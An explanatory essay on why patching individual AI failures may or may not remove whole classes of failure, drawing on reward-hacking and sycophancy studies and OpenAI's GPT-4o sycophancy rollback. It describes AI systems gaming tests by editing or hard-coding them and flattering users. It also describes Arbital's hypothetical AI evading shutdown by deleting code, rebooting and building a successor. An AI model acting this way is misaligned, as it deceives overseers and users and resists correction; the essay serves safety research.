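# Patching individual AI failures versus eliminating whole classes of failure

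## What a patch is and what a class of failure is

A patch is a repair aimed at one observed failure of an AI system, or at one known way of causing it. The word comes from software, where a programmer fixes a particular flaw and leaves the rest of the program alone. A class of failure is a set of failures that people expect to appear and disappear together because they share a cause. A repair usually starts from the one failure in the class that somebody happened to see. Developers and researchers disagree about how often the repair also fixes the neighbouring failures, which are the other members of the class.

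Suppose a small firm asks a coding agent (a language model that can open files, write code and run it) for a function that calculates postage from a parcel's weight. The firm supplies five tests, each with a weight and the right price, and the agent's function passes four. The agent then changes the expected price in the fifth test to match what its function returns. When the firm notices, it adds a rule against modifying tests. On the next attempt, the agent leaves the test file alone but writes a function that checks for the five weights in the tests and returns their expected prices. The function passes every test but returns the wrong price for a sixth parcel of a different weight.

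The rule did stop the test edits. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether hard-coding the answers is a new problem or the old one again. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) documented both behaviours in leading models of that year. It gave them coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model could pass only by taking a shortcut.

### How a chat model is made

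A chat model starts as a program for predicting text. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares how a base model and the finished chat model made from it respond to the same message, in which someone overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The base model continues the text because nothing in its training has marked the message as one side of a conversation.

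Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. The developer first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer scores them with a set of reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

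Many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact formula, as RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out. To produce the scores, developers therefore often collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe two alternatives in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. An AI judge can replace the human one, or an automatic checker can do the scoring, as when a test suite runs the model's code. The checker records only whether the code passed or failed, not how it reached that result.

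Finally, the developer builds a system around the model, with a chat window, tools, filters and standing instructions, then releases it and keeps updating it.

### Four kinds of failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to get into a neighbour's car, then give the instructions when the user rewords the request.

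In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message contains an instruction to forward private correspondence to a stranger, and the assistant does so.

Sycophancy, which can occur without an attacker, is telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a new haiku. The model praises the poem's haunting atmosphere but doesn't mention that the last line is one syllable too long for the 5-7-5 pattern.

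Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task that the measure stands for. The postage agent did it twice. Wang and colleagues put the idea in symbols. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true worth of answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ the score that training actually uses. The difference between them,

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

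is the proxy gap, and reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers that raise $\tilde{r}$ while lowering $r^*$. For the postage function, $\tilde{r}$ is the number of tests passed and $r^*$ is how well it prices parcels in general. Hard-coding scores five out of five on the first and is nearly worthless on the second.

These names describe behaviour, but a class of failure depends on cause, so the names may not match the classes. Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy as another way of exploiting the proxy gap, since human raters tend to reward agreement. That would put the flattered poet and the doctored test in the same class. Even within coding, researchers classify behaviours differently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with tests and overfitting to visible tests as separate behaviours, whereas *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through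 Representation Engineering* (2026) labels either one a "hack". *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) excludes merely reading the test file from its definition.

### Where a repair can enter

Developers can make repairs at nearly every stage of this process, and the quickest repairs leave the model's weights unchanged. A filter is a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it recognises as harmful. The firm could install one that rejects any change to a test file. It could also put its rule against modifying tests in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

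A developer can also roll back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI used both the system prompt and a rollback to counter a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and the full rollback took about a day. A rollback also removes any other improvements the update made.

Repairs to the model itself take longer. The developer can add training examples of the behaviour it wants, such as an agent reporting that the fifth test looks suspect and stopping. Adversarial training pairs such examples with inputs designed to make the model fail. Changing the reward signal addresses the cause more directly. If training gave full reward for any pass, the firm's supplier could stop rewarding hard-coded passes.

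The remaining option is to redesign the software around the model so that the failure has fewer opportunities to occur. Zhong and colleagues tried this with their contradictory tests. Hiding the tests from the agents cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the agents from editing tests, but it didn't stop special-casing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents longer tasks with tools. A combination of such measures there cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate on the tasks stayed at about 83%.

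OpenAI used several of these repairs on one harmless habit. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The reward signal for that personality had scored answers higher when they contained creature words. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool.

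A search of the training data for GPT-5.5 found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as goblins. The habit had also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. As mentions of goblins increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. An instruction that names goblins and a change to the reward that favoured them are both repairs, but only the change to the reward acts on something all the creatures might share.

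### What a repair can do to a failure

Suppose the firm's supplier has made its repair and the agent no longer edits test files. Four quite different things may have happened.

The repair may have fixed only the observed case. The agent still hard-codes answers now and then, as often as it did before.

The patch may also have fixed related failures, so that the agent stops hard-coding as well as editing tests, and says so when it cannot pass a test honestly. Zhong and colleagues saw something similar when they changed only the wording of their instructions. Under the looser versions, which already forbade editing the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of one set of impossible tasks. Under the strictest version, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test rather than bend the code to fit it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%. The strict wording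 helped GPT-5 less on harder tasks spread over many files, where it cheated 54% of the time, compared with 66% under a looser version.

A patch can also shift the failure elsewhere. This is worse than leaving related failures unchanged, because the patch makes one of them more common. The agent, for example, hard-codes more than it did before once the easier exploit is blocked. For *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers copied a model partway through reinforcement learning, when it was already exploiting flaws in its tests. They continued training each copy with two of three families of exploit blocked, a different pair for each copy. In every case, the hacking concentrated on the family that still earned reward.

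The last possibility is that the tests miss the failure because the agent behaves well under the conditions the developer checks and badly under others. Another copy from the same experiment suggests how this can happen. The researchers trained it for 80 steps on a correct reward, and its rate of hacking fell to 3%, which would have encouraged anyone testing it at that point. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking climbed back to a sustained level in 22 steps, compared with 164 for a model starting fresh. The retraining had suppressed the behaviour but left most of the model's readiness for it in place.

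For the postage agent the four results look like this:

| Result of the repair | Test edits, when checked | Hard-coding, when checked | In use, outside the checked conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the observed case is fixed | Gone | As common as before | Much as in the checks |
| Neighbours are fixed too | Gone | Gone or rarer | Much as in the checks |
| The failure moves elsewhere | Gone | More common than before | Much as in the checks |
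| The failure is hidden from the tests | Gone | May be gone | One or both persist |

The first column is the same in every row, so one cannot distinguish these results by rerunning the failed case, which is the natural way to confirm a repair.

### Two expectations

A good deal of safety planning depends on whether repairing one failure also repairs similar ones. If it commonly does, a developer can collect failures, repair each one, and expect the accumulated repairs to protect users in situations that nobody tested. Otherwise, each new tool, language or kind of task brings its own failures, and the developer can infer little about the next one from a long record of successful patches.

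There are two reasons for the hopeful expectation. First, imperfect repairs can add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which are each imperfect but protect much better together, provided that they fail independently. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the most effective single measure cut exploits by 41.5%, and all the measures together cut them by 87.7%. Second, training generalises. The goblins spread well beyond the setting that rewarded them, and good habits can probably spread in the same way. A model trained to report a faulty test might come to report other obstacles too.

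Doubts about patching are older than today's chat models. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, describes a hypothetical future AI with a shutdown button. The AI deletes the shutdown code because it can pursue its goals better while running. The programmers penalise deleting the code, so the AI arranges to reboot after each shutdown. They penalise that, and it builds a second system to carry on its work while it is off. Once a patch blocks the AI's best option, the next best is likely to be very similar.

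A companion entry, *Nearest unblocked strategy*, gives three conditions for expecting this: the system is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near equivalents of the forbidden act, and the designers lack a complete specification of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because one can go through every square, so a patch there can be final. Programming meets the second condition, and a postage function specified only by five tests meets the third. Whether present systems meet the first is debatable. An agent that edits tests because training has rewarded it for passes by any route meets it fairly well, but one that has picked up a sloppy habit from its examples may drop the habit when told to.

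Some recent work suggests that patching individual failures may not eliminate the whole class. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained models in simulated systems of rules and added a patch each time a model found a loophole. When they extended five of these simulations from 10 rounds to 100, loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many of the patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, and later exploits worked the same way while looking more compliant. Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that ad-hoc patches are insufficient against reward hacking. But the failure of patches that miss the mechanism is weak evidence against patches that address it, and Arbital itself cautions that calling a problem patch-resistant does not make it unsolvable.

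Much depends on whether the failures that people group together also share a cause inside the model. Arbital accepts that some abilities have a common core, so that a system able to prove several very hard theorems needs no separate programming to prove the next, but doubts that human values do. Honest work on a failing test may or may not have such a core. The agent may have learned either "leave test files alone" or "a pass counts only if the code works" from the repair, since both rules fit the one failure the firm saw.

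## Deciding which failures belong to one class

We can't judge whether a repair generalised until we define the class of failures it should cover. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 5. Its developer trains it to stop agreeing with wrong arithmetic, and it also stops agreeing with wrong claims about capital cities and translations. But it still tells users that weak business plans are brilliant and encourages a man who intends to stop taking his heart medicine. If the class is agreeing with factual errors, these results show that the repair generalised to every related case tested. If the class is sycophancy, the same results show that it missed flattery and the endorsement of harmful plans.

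A developer can group failures by how they look, what method triggers them, or what causes them. Failures belong to one class when they share a cause, but the cause is the hardest of the three to observe, so people usually start with appearance or trigger and hope the grouped failures share a cause.

### Failures that look alike

Many tests of sycophancy add a wrong opinion to a question that has a right answer and check whether the model adopts it. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the class to personal advice, where there is often no right answer. It defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in company. The definition covers five behaviours: comforting users without criticism, siding with them in moral conflicts, hedging, suggesting ways to cope rather than ways to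 change the situation, and accepting questionable assumptions in the request.

One person in the dataset couldn't find a bin in a park, left bags of rubbish on a tree branch, and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up. Across eight models available in early 2025, 76% of replies comforted the user, compared with 22% of human replies, and 90% accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of human replies. When Reddit readers had judged the person asking to be at fault, the models sided with that person in 42% of cases.

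A model's factual sycophancy was a poor guide to its social sycophancy. Gemini-1.5-Flash was the least socially sycophantic of the eight models and GPT-4o was among the most, but an earlier study had found Gemini-1.5-Flash more sycophantic than GPT-4o about facts. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different tests. Still, someone who chose between these two models based on the factual results would have picked the more socially sycophantic one for advice.

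Even the five social behaviours may not share a cause. Cheng and colleagues found that comforting and hedging were easier to reduce than the other three. They also found that, in the paired comparisons developers use in training, the preferred answers contained more comforting and hedging than the rejected ones, but no more coping advice or acceptance of the user's framing. Human preferences may therefore explain some of these behaviours better than others.

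Where the boundary of a class is drawn can determine whether a repair counts as a success. Cheng and colleagues tried asking for direct advice, even if critical. When Llama-4-Scout had to give only a verdict, this request cut the share of blameworthy people it excused from 34% to 8%, but raised the share of blameless people it condemned from 38% to 77%. If the class is siding with the user, the repair worked very well. But if the underlying problem is that the model doesn't weigh the facts of the dispute, the new condemnations belong to the same class as the old excuses, and that class is as large as before.

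Defining the class by visible behaviour can also put good answers in it. *FIGS* (2026), a later evaluation, criticises the scorer that detects comforting language because it flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. Deliberately cold replies passed, so a developer could empty the class by making the chatbot curt. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a stricter test in the current version of the framework. The test presents both sides of the same conflict and counts a failure when the model tells each party that they are in the right, a result that warmth alone cannot explain.

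Asking people does not settle the boundary either. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants read conversations and rated the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Correlations between the groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so they were related but distinct. However, the ratings measure what readers perceive, and readers cannot see whether one mechanism or three produced the conversation. In a survey of experts by Ye and colleagues, which *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) summarises, 94.3% agreed that AI sycophancy is a problem, but their agreement on particular cases was only 0.184 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

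### Failures with the same trigger

Grouping failures by trigger gives a clearer boundary, because a tester can produce new examples on demand. One trigger is a user stating a wrong opinion along with the question. Another is a user responding to a correct answer with "are you sure?" but no argument. Both can lead to the same wrong answer. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), earlier studies of models' internals had not examined whether the two triggers act through the same mechanism.

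Giving way when a user pushes back and agreeing with a wrong opinion in the user's first message may not belong to the same class of failure. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) examined the first behaviour in Google's Gemma-3. It compared attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The heads most closely associated with giving way attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees. Steering these heads reduced the behaviour, possibly because the model then relied more on its first, correct answer. If so, the same repair may do much less when the user's first message contains the wrong opinion, because the model has no earlier answer to rely on.

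One trigger can also produce several failures at once. A chatbot that replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" has flattered the user and conceded a fact to them. Telling whether those are one failure or two requires looking for what caused them.

### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for it in activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They collected activations $h$ from a set of responses that show a behaviour, $D^+$, and a set that don't, $D^-$, and subtracted one average from the other:

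$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} h.$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha w$, steers the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it steers the model away. If a single mechanism produced both false agreement and flattery, steering the model towards or away from one should have the same effect on the other.

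Steering one behaviour mostly had little effect on the others. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the model's layers, while the most affected of the other behaviours changed by 1.0 point. The separation was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and another behaviour's by 7.9.

False agreement was also separable from honest agreement, where the user is right. The researchers compared the directions for the two behaviors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0.99 in Qwen's early layers but fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. In principle, a repair can therefore reduce false agreement without reducing honest agreement, though a crude one may reduce both.

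These results show that the behaviours can be steered separately, but not that a training repair would affect them separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each kind in the mixture. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a compatible structure, in which several modes of sycophancy share one dominant axis but differ along less prominent ones. A developer who trains on examples of both flattery and false agreement may well reduce both, which is useful but is weak evidence that training on either one alone would have reduced the other.

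The boundary of a class may also differ between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the internal directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered the other behaviour about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59%, but the factual direction changed it by only 19%. A repair for factual sycophancy that also works on opinions in Gemma could largely fail to do so in Llama.

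There is less evidence on endorsing harmful plans, and most of it is behavioural. Vennemeyer and colleagues left emotional validation and acceptance of framing out of their experiments, and their natural test conversations covered agreement but not praise. False agreement and flattery look like separate classes in the models they studied. Endorsing harmful plans may be a third class, or several.

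### Why some classes resist patches

A developer who knows which failures belong to a class may still be unable to eliminate them one at a time. Arbital traces patch resistance to two sources that work differently.

One is a goal that survives the patch. Let $U_i$ be the quantity an AI maximises in round $i$, and let $X_i$ be the best act it can find, which its designers dislike. They write a penalty $P_i$ that covers everything they recognise as $X_i$, and add it:

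$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is a large negative number for the forbidden acts and zero for the rest. Whatever made $X_i$ score well under $U_i$ is still there. An act that keeps most of those advantages and falls just outside the penalty now scores highest, and it will probably resemble $X_i$. The AI with the shutdown button moved from deleting code to rebooting in this way. In the example that *Nearest unblocked strategy* works through, there are also quiet intervals. Once a patch is in place, the best remaining act may be harmless, and the AI goes back to helping people take out the rubbish until greater ability brings a new option within reach. Its designers could easily mistake such an interval for success.

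The other source is a target too complicated for simple corrections to specify. In Arbital's example, designers want an AI to do good, notice that good things tend to make people smile, and have it maximise smiling. The AI proposes to fix people's lips in place with metal pins. When the designers change the target to the brain states behind smiles, it proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates. When they require happiness to come from natural events, it proposes to put everyone in a simulated world. Each description matches what the designers want in ordinary cases but not in the extreme cases a maximiser ends up in. If what they want depends on many independent considerations, correcting one leaves the rest unspecified.

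Sycophancy has some of this complexity, and there may be no short rule that separates kindness from flattery. Cheng and colleagues point out that some users want emotional validation, and that replacing hedged advice with confident advice can backfire when the advice is wrong.

### When one core covers the class

Arbital's *Correlated coverage* describes the opposite case. A domain has correlated coverage if an advanced system that handles many of its problems the way people want will probably handle all of them that way. The main example is working out what is true. Human brains evolved to identify poisonous plants and scheming rivals, yet people later discovered general relativity, because both tasks use much the same core method of revising beliefs in light of evidence and preferring simple explanations.

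Arbital expresses doubt that human values have such a core. An AI might decide 1,000 issues correctly, all of which happen to depend on 12 considerations. If issue 1,001 depends on a thirteenth, the earlier successes don't show how the AI will decide it. Arbital expresses hope that some parts of safety do have a core, and suggests keeping side effects small and allowing people to correct the system as candidates. A long run of passes is therefore strong evidence for a repair only where there is a core.

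The argument about surviving goals applies to a system with an explicit goal and penalties attached. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to *Nearest unblocked strategy* that people are unlikely to build such a system because the approach looks doomed. Language models aren't built that way. Their developers usually add examples rather than another penalty, and the model has to infer a rule from those examples.

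*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores that difference with a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. If its designers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and if they forbid that too, it moves on to another colour. A robot that treats the prohibitions as examples might instead learn not to break any vases. One commenter argued that neural networks favour this outcome because they tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones. Another replied that the argument fails badly when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. The post's author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post, but the objection still matters for sycophancy. "Agree with the user" is simpler than "agree with the user when the user is right", and a rater who doesn't check the facts may reward both rules equally.

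Some of Arbital's assumptions apply again under reinforcement learning. Training searches for answers that score well, even though the finished model may not search for anything when it answers. Blocking one exploit leaves the other flaws in the score available, which is probably why hacking shifted to whichever exploits still raised the score in the experiment that blocked two of three exploit families. The argument about complicated targets also partly applies. A language model learns a lot about what people mean from its training text, so nobody has to define happiness for it in terms of smiles, but the proxy gap remains.

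Patch resistance is therefore most likely in language models when training optimizes hard for a flawed score, while correlated coverage is most likely when the model already represents the relevant distinction and only needs to act on it. Agreeing with a user's factual errors may be an example of the latter. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a consistent internal difference between false and genuine agreement across nine datasets, so a repair would not have to teach the model that difference from scratch.

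### Measuring a boundary by transfer

A more direct way to find a boundary is to change one failure and measure what happens to the others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with sycophancy, length bias and code gaming in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their sycophancy test checked whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias is padding answers because the reward model, which scores them, favours long ones. Code gaming covers both of the postage agent's tricks.

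In the first stage they trained one model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. At the same time they trained a detector, the Auditor, which takes the reward model's internal activations for a response and estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuine. In the second stage they froze the Auditor and used it to adjust the reward $R$ in ordinary training:

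$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how severe the adjustment is. With $\gamma = 2$, a response keeps 4% of its reward if the Auditor assigns it a 20% probability of being genuine.

Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broad misbehaviour. Sycophancy and code gaming belong to one class if failures are grouped by whether they appear together.

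The detectors' results suggest a different boundary. Beigi and colleagues measured the detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector correctly ranks a randomly chosen genuine response against a randomly chosen exploitative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Detectors tested on the failure they were trained on scored between 0.79 and 0.84. Those trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, did nearly as well, at 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming reached only 0.55 to 0.62.

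The repairs transferred in much the same pattern. Length here is in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Average answer length | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

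The sycophancy Auditor reduced length 91% as much as the dedicated length Auditor did, and the length Auditor reduced sycophancy 89% as much as the dedicated sycophancy Auditor did. The sycophancy and length Auditors reduced code gaming only 31% and 23% as much, respectively, as the dedicated code-gaming Auditor did. The code-gaming Auditor reduced both sycophancy and length a little over half as much as the Auditors dedicated to them did.

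Even these partial successes may depend little on the Auditor recognising the exploit. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on randomly chosen examples of supposed exploits, and its AUC was only 0.58. It still cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.2%, length from 341 tokens to 238, and code gaming from 56.9% to 39.6%. Each of these reductions is slightly larger than any that transferred between code gaming and the other two failures. The comparison is rough because the models differ a little, but almost any reduction in reward seems to limit hacking somewhat. The reductions that transferred between sycophancy and length bias are well above those from the randomly trained Auditor.

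For this kind of repair, then, the class includes sycophancy and length bias but not code gaming. For the spread of bad habits during training, the class includes all three, so one repair may not fix all the failures that arise together. This may be because a general tendency to exploit the scorer spreads between tasks, while the traces each exploit leaves in the reward model depend on the task. A repair that acted on the tendency might address all three failures, whereas one that detects the traces addresses only exploits that leave similar ones.

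The experiments used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems. Their sycophancy test covered only whether the models gave way on facts, so it doesn't show whether flattery and the endorsement of harmful plans belong to the same class. The chatbot's developer could test this the same way, by measuring both behaviors before and after the training on sums.

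## Finding the cause: the GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

Researchers who study shared causes usually alter a model on purpose and watch what else changes. When a chatbot goes wrong in public, its developer has to start from the complaints and work back to whatever changed. OpenAI has published two accounts of doing this for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, after an update made it noticeably more sycophantic.

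The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Its staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

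Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Evidence about how sycophancy divides inside models suggests that some of these may be separate classes of failure. But they all got worse in one update, so something in that update's training probably contributed to all of them.

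### How helpful changes can add up to a harmful one

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had looked at how users reacted to an answer and had not fully considered how their interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer account, published later the same week, gives a more complicated explanation.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

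A small invented example shows how this can happen. A user with no savings writes that she will resign tomorrow to sell candles, and asks what the chatbot thinks. During training the model produces two answers. The frank one likes the candles but points out that she would have nothing to live on if they didn't sell. The flattering one congratulates her on her courage. Training scores an answer $y$ by adding up several signals $r_i$, each multiplied by a weight $w_i$:

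$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Let the primary signal give the frank answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 5. A signal that predicts thumbs-up clicks gives them 4 and 9. Another, which rewards answers for sounding personal, gives them 3 and 8. The totals depend on which signals the developer includes:

| Weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.0 | 5.0 |
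| Primary 0.8, thumbs 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Primary 0.8, personal 0.2 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Primary 0.6, thumbs 0.2, personal 0.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

With either new signal alone, the frank answer still scores comfortably higher than the flattering one. When the developer uses both, the flattering answer scores higher, and reinforcement learning starts to make answers like it more common. The frank answer is still 3 points ahead on the primary signal, but at a weight of 0.6 that lead contributes only 1.8 points, while the two new signals together contribute 2.0 points in favour of the flattering answer.

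An engineer who tried the changes one at a time would have approved both. OpenAI's procedure is somewhat similar. The company often tests many minor adjustments independently, combines them into a single model, and then evaluates that model for launch. A harmful interaction between adjustments may not appear until they are combined, so the final evaluation has to catch it.

The example also shows why looking for a single cause can be misleading. Removing the thumbs signal, removing the personal signal, or giving the primary signal more weight would each put the frank answer back in front, but with different leads. If the developer removes only the thumbs signal, the frank answer leads by 1.4 points instead of the original 3, and another well-meant addition could reverse the order again. Sycophancy would then return after a change that seemed unrelated.

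### How good the diagnosis is

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. The most direct check would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measure sycophancy in each version. Neither account reports such an experiment. The explanation fits the facts, but a reader can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed compared with the other changes.

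Outside evidence on whether users reward agreement is mixed. Myra Cheng, whose earlier work defined social sycophancy, led a study of 11 leading models, published in *Science* in March 2026. People trusted and preferred a chatbot more when it justified their convictions, according to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026). If their clicks follow the same preference, a reward signal built from those clicks will favour flattery.

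In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found a slight preference in the other direction. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Some people first talked to an ordinary chatbot, and others to one the researchers had prompted to be more sycophantic. The second group rated their chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference is only weakly significant.

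These results can both be right. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary chatbots may already flatter about as much as people like, so adding more gains nothing. People may also want different things in different conversations, such as support in a quarrel with a friend but correct arithmetic in an investment decision. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might therefore push a model towards sycophancy in some kinds of conversation and less, or not at all, in others. A developer would have to measure the effect in each kind.

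### Why the checks missed it

Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks on the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets to test areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm done by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but no test in its deployment process tracked sycophancy.

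OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model on such clicks. If flattery earned approval in training, it would earn approval in the A/B test too, so the good result was much weaker evidence than it looked. In the candle example, this would be like using the thumbs signal again to check the last row of the table.

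Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, came closest to noticing the problem. Some told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch, which it later described as the wrong call.

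The testers' unease was useful because it didn't depend on the measurements that had gone wrong. But it was hard to act on, since a company that delayed every update after a vague objection might release very little. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. A specific test for sycophancy could have turned their impression into something to investigate.

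### What each repair could reach

The new system prompt could affect every ChatGPT conversation within hours, but it treated only the symptoms, because the underlying model kept whatever preference for agreement it had learned. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts are easy to modify but influence a model's outputs less than changes in post-training do.

A prompt's effect on related failures depends on how the model interprets the instruction. An instruction against flattery would probably remove some gushing praise, but it might do less for the user with the candles, because a model can encourage her to resign in sober language. In the *Science* study, making the chatbot's delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference to the results, co-author Cinoo Lee told WTOP News. This suggests that a prompt that changed only the tone would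 remove the visible sign of sycophancy without reducing its effect on people.

The rollback reached further in one respect, because restoring the old model removed everything the update had caused, including any effects nobody had noticed. OpenAI didn't need a correct diagnosis to do this. The rollback could remove the flattery, fuelling of anger and impulsive advice all together, to the extent that the update had caused them, but not any sycophancy the earlier version already had.

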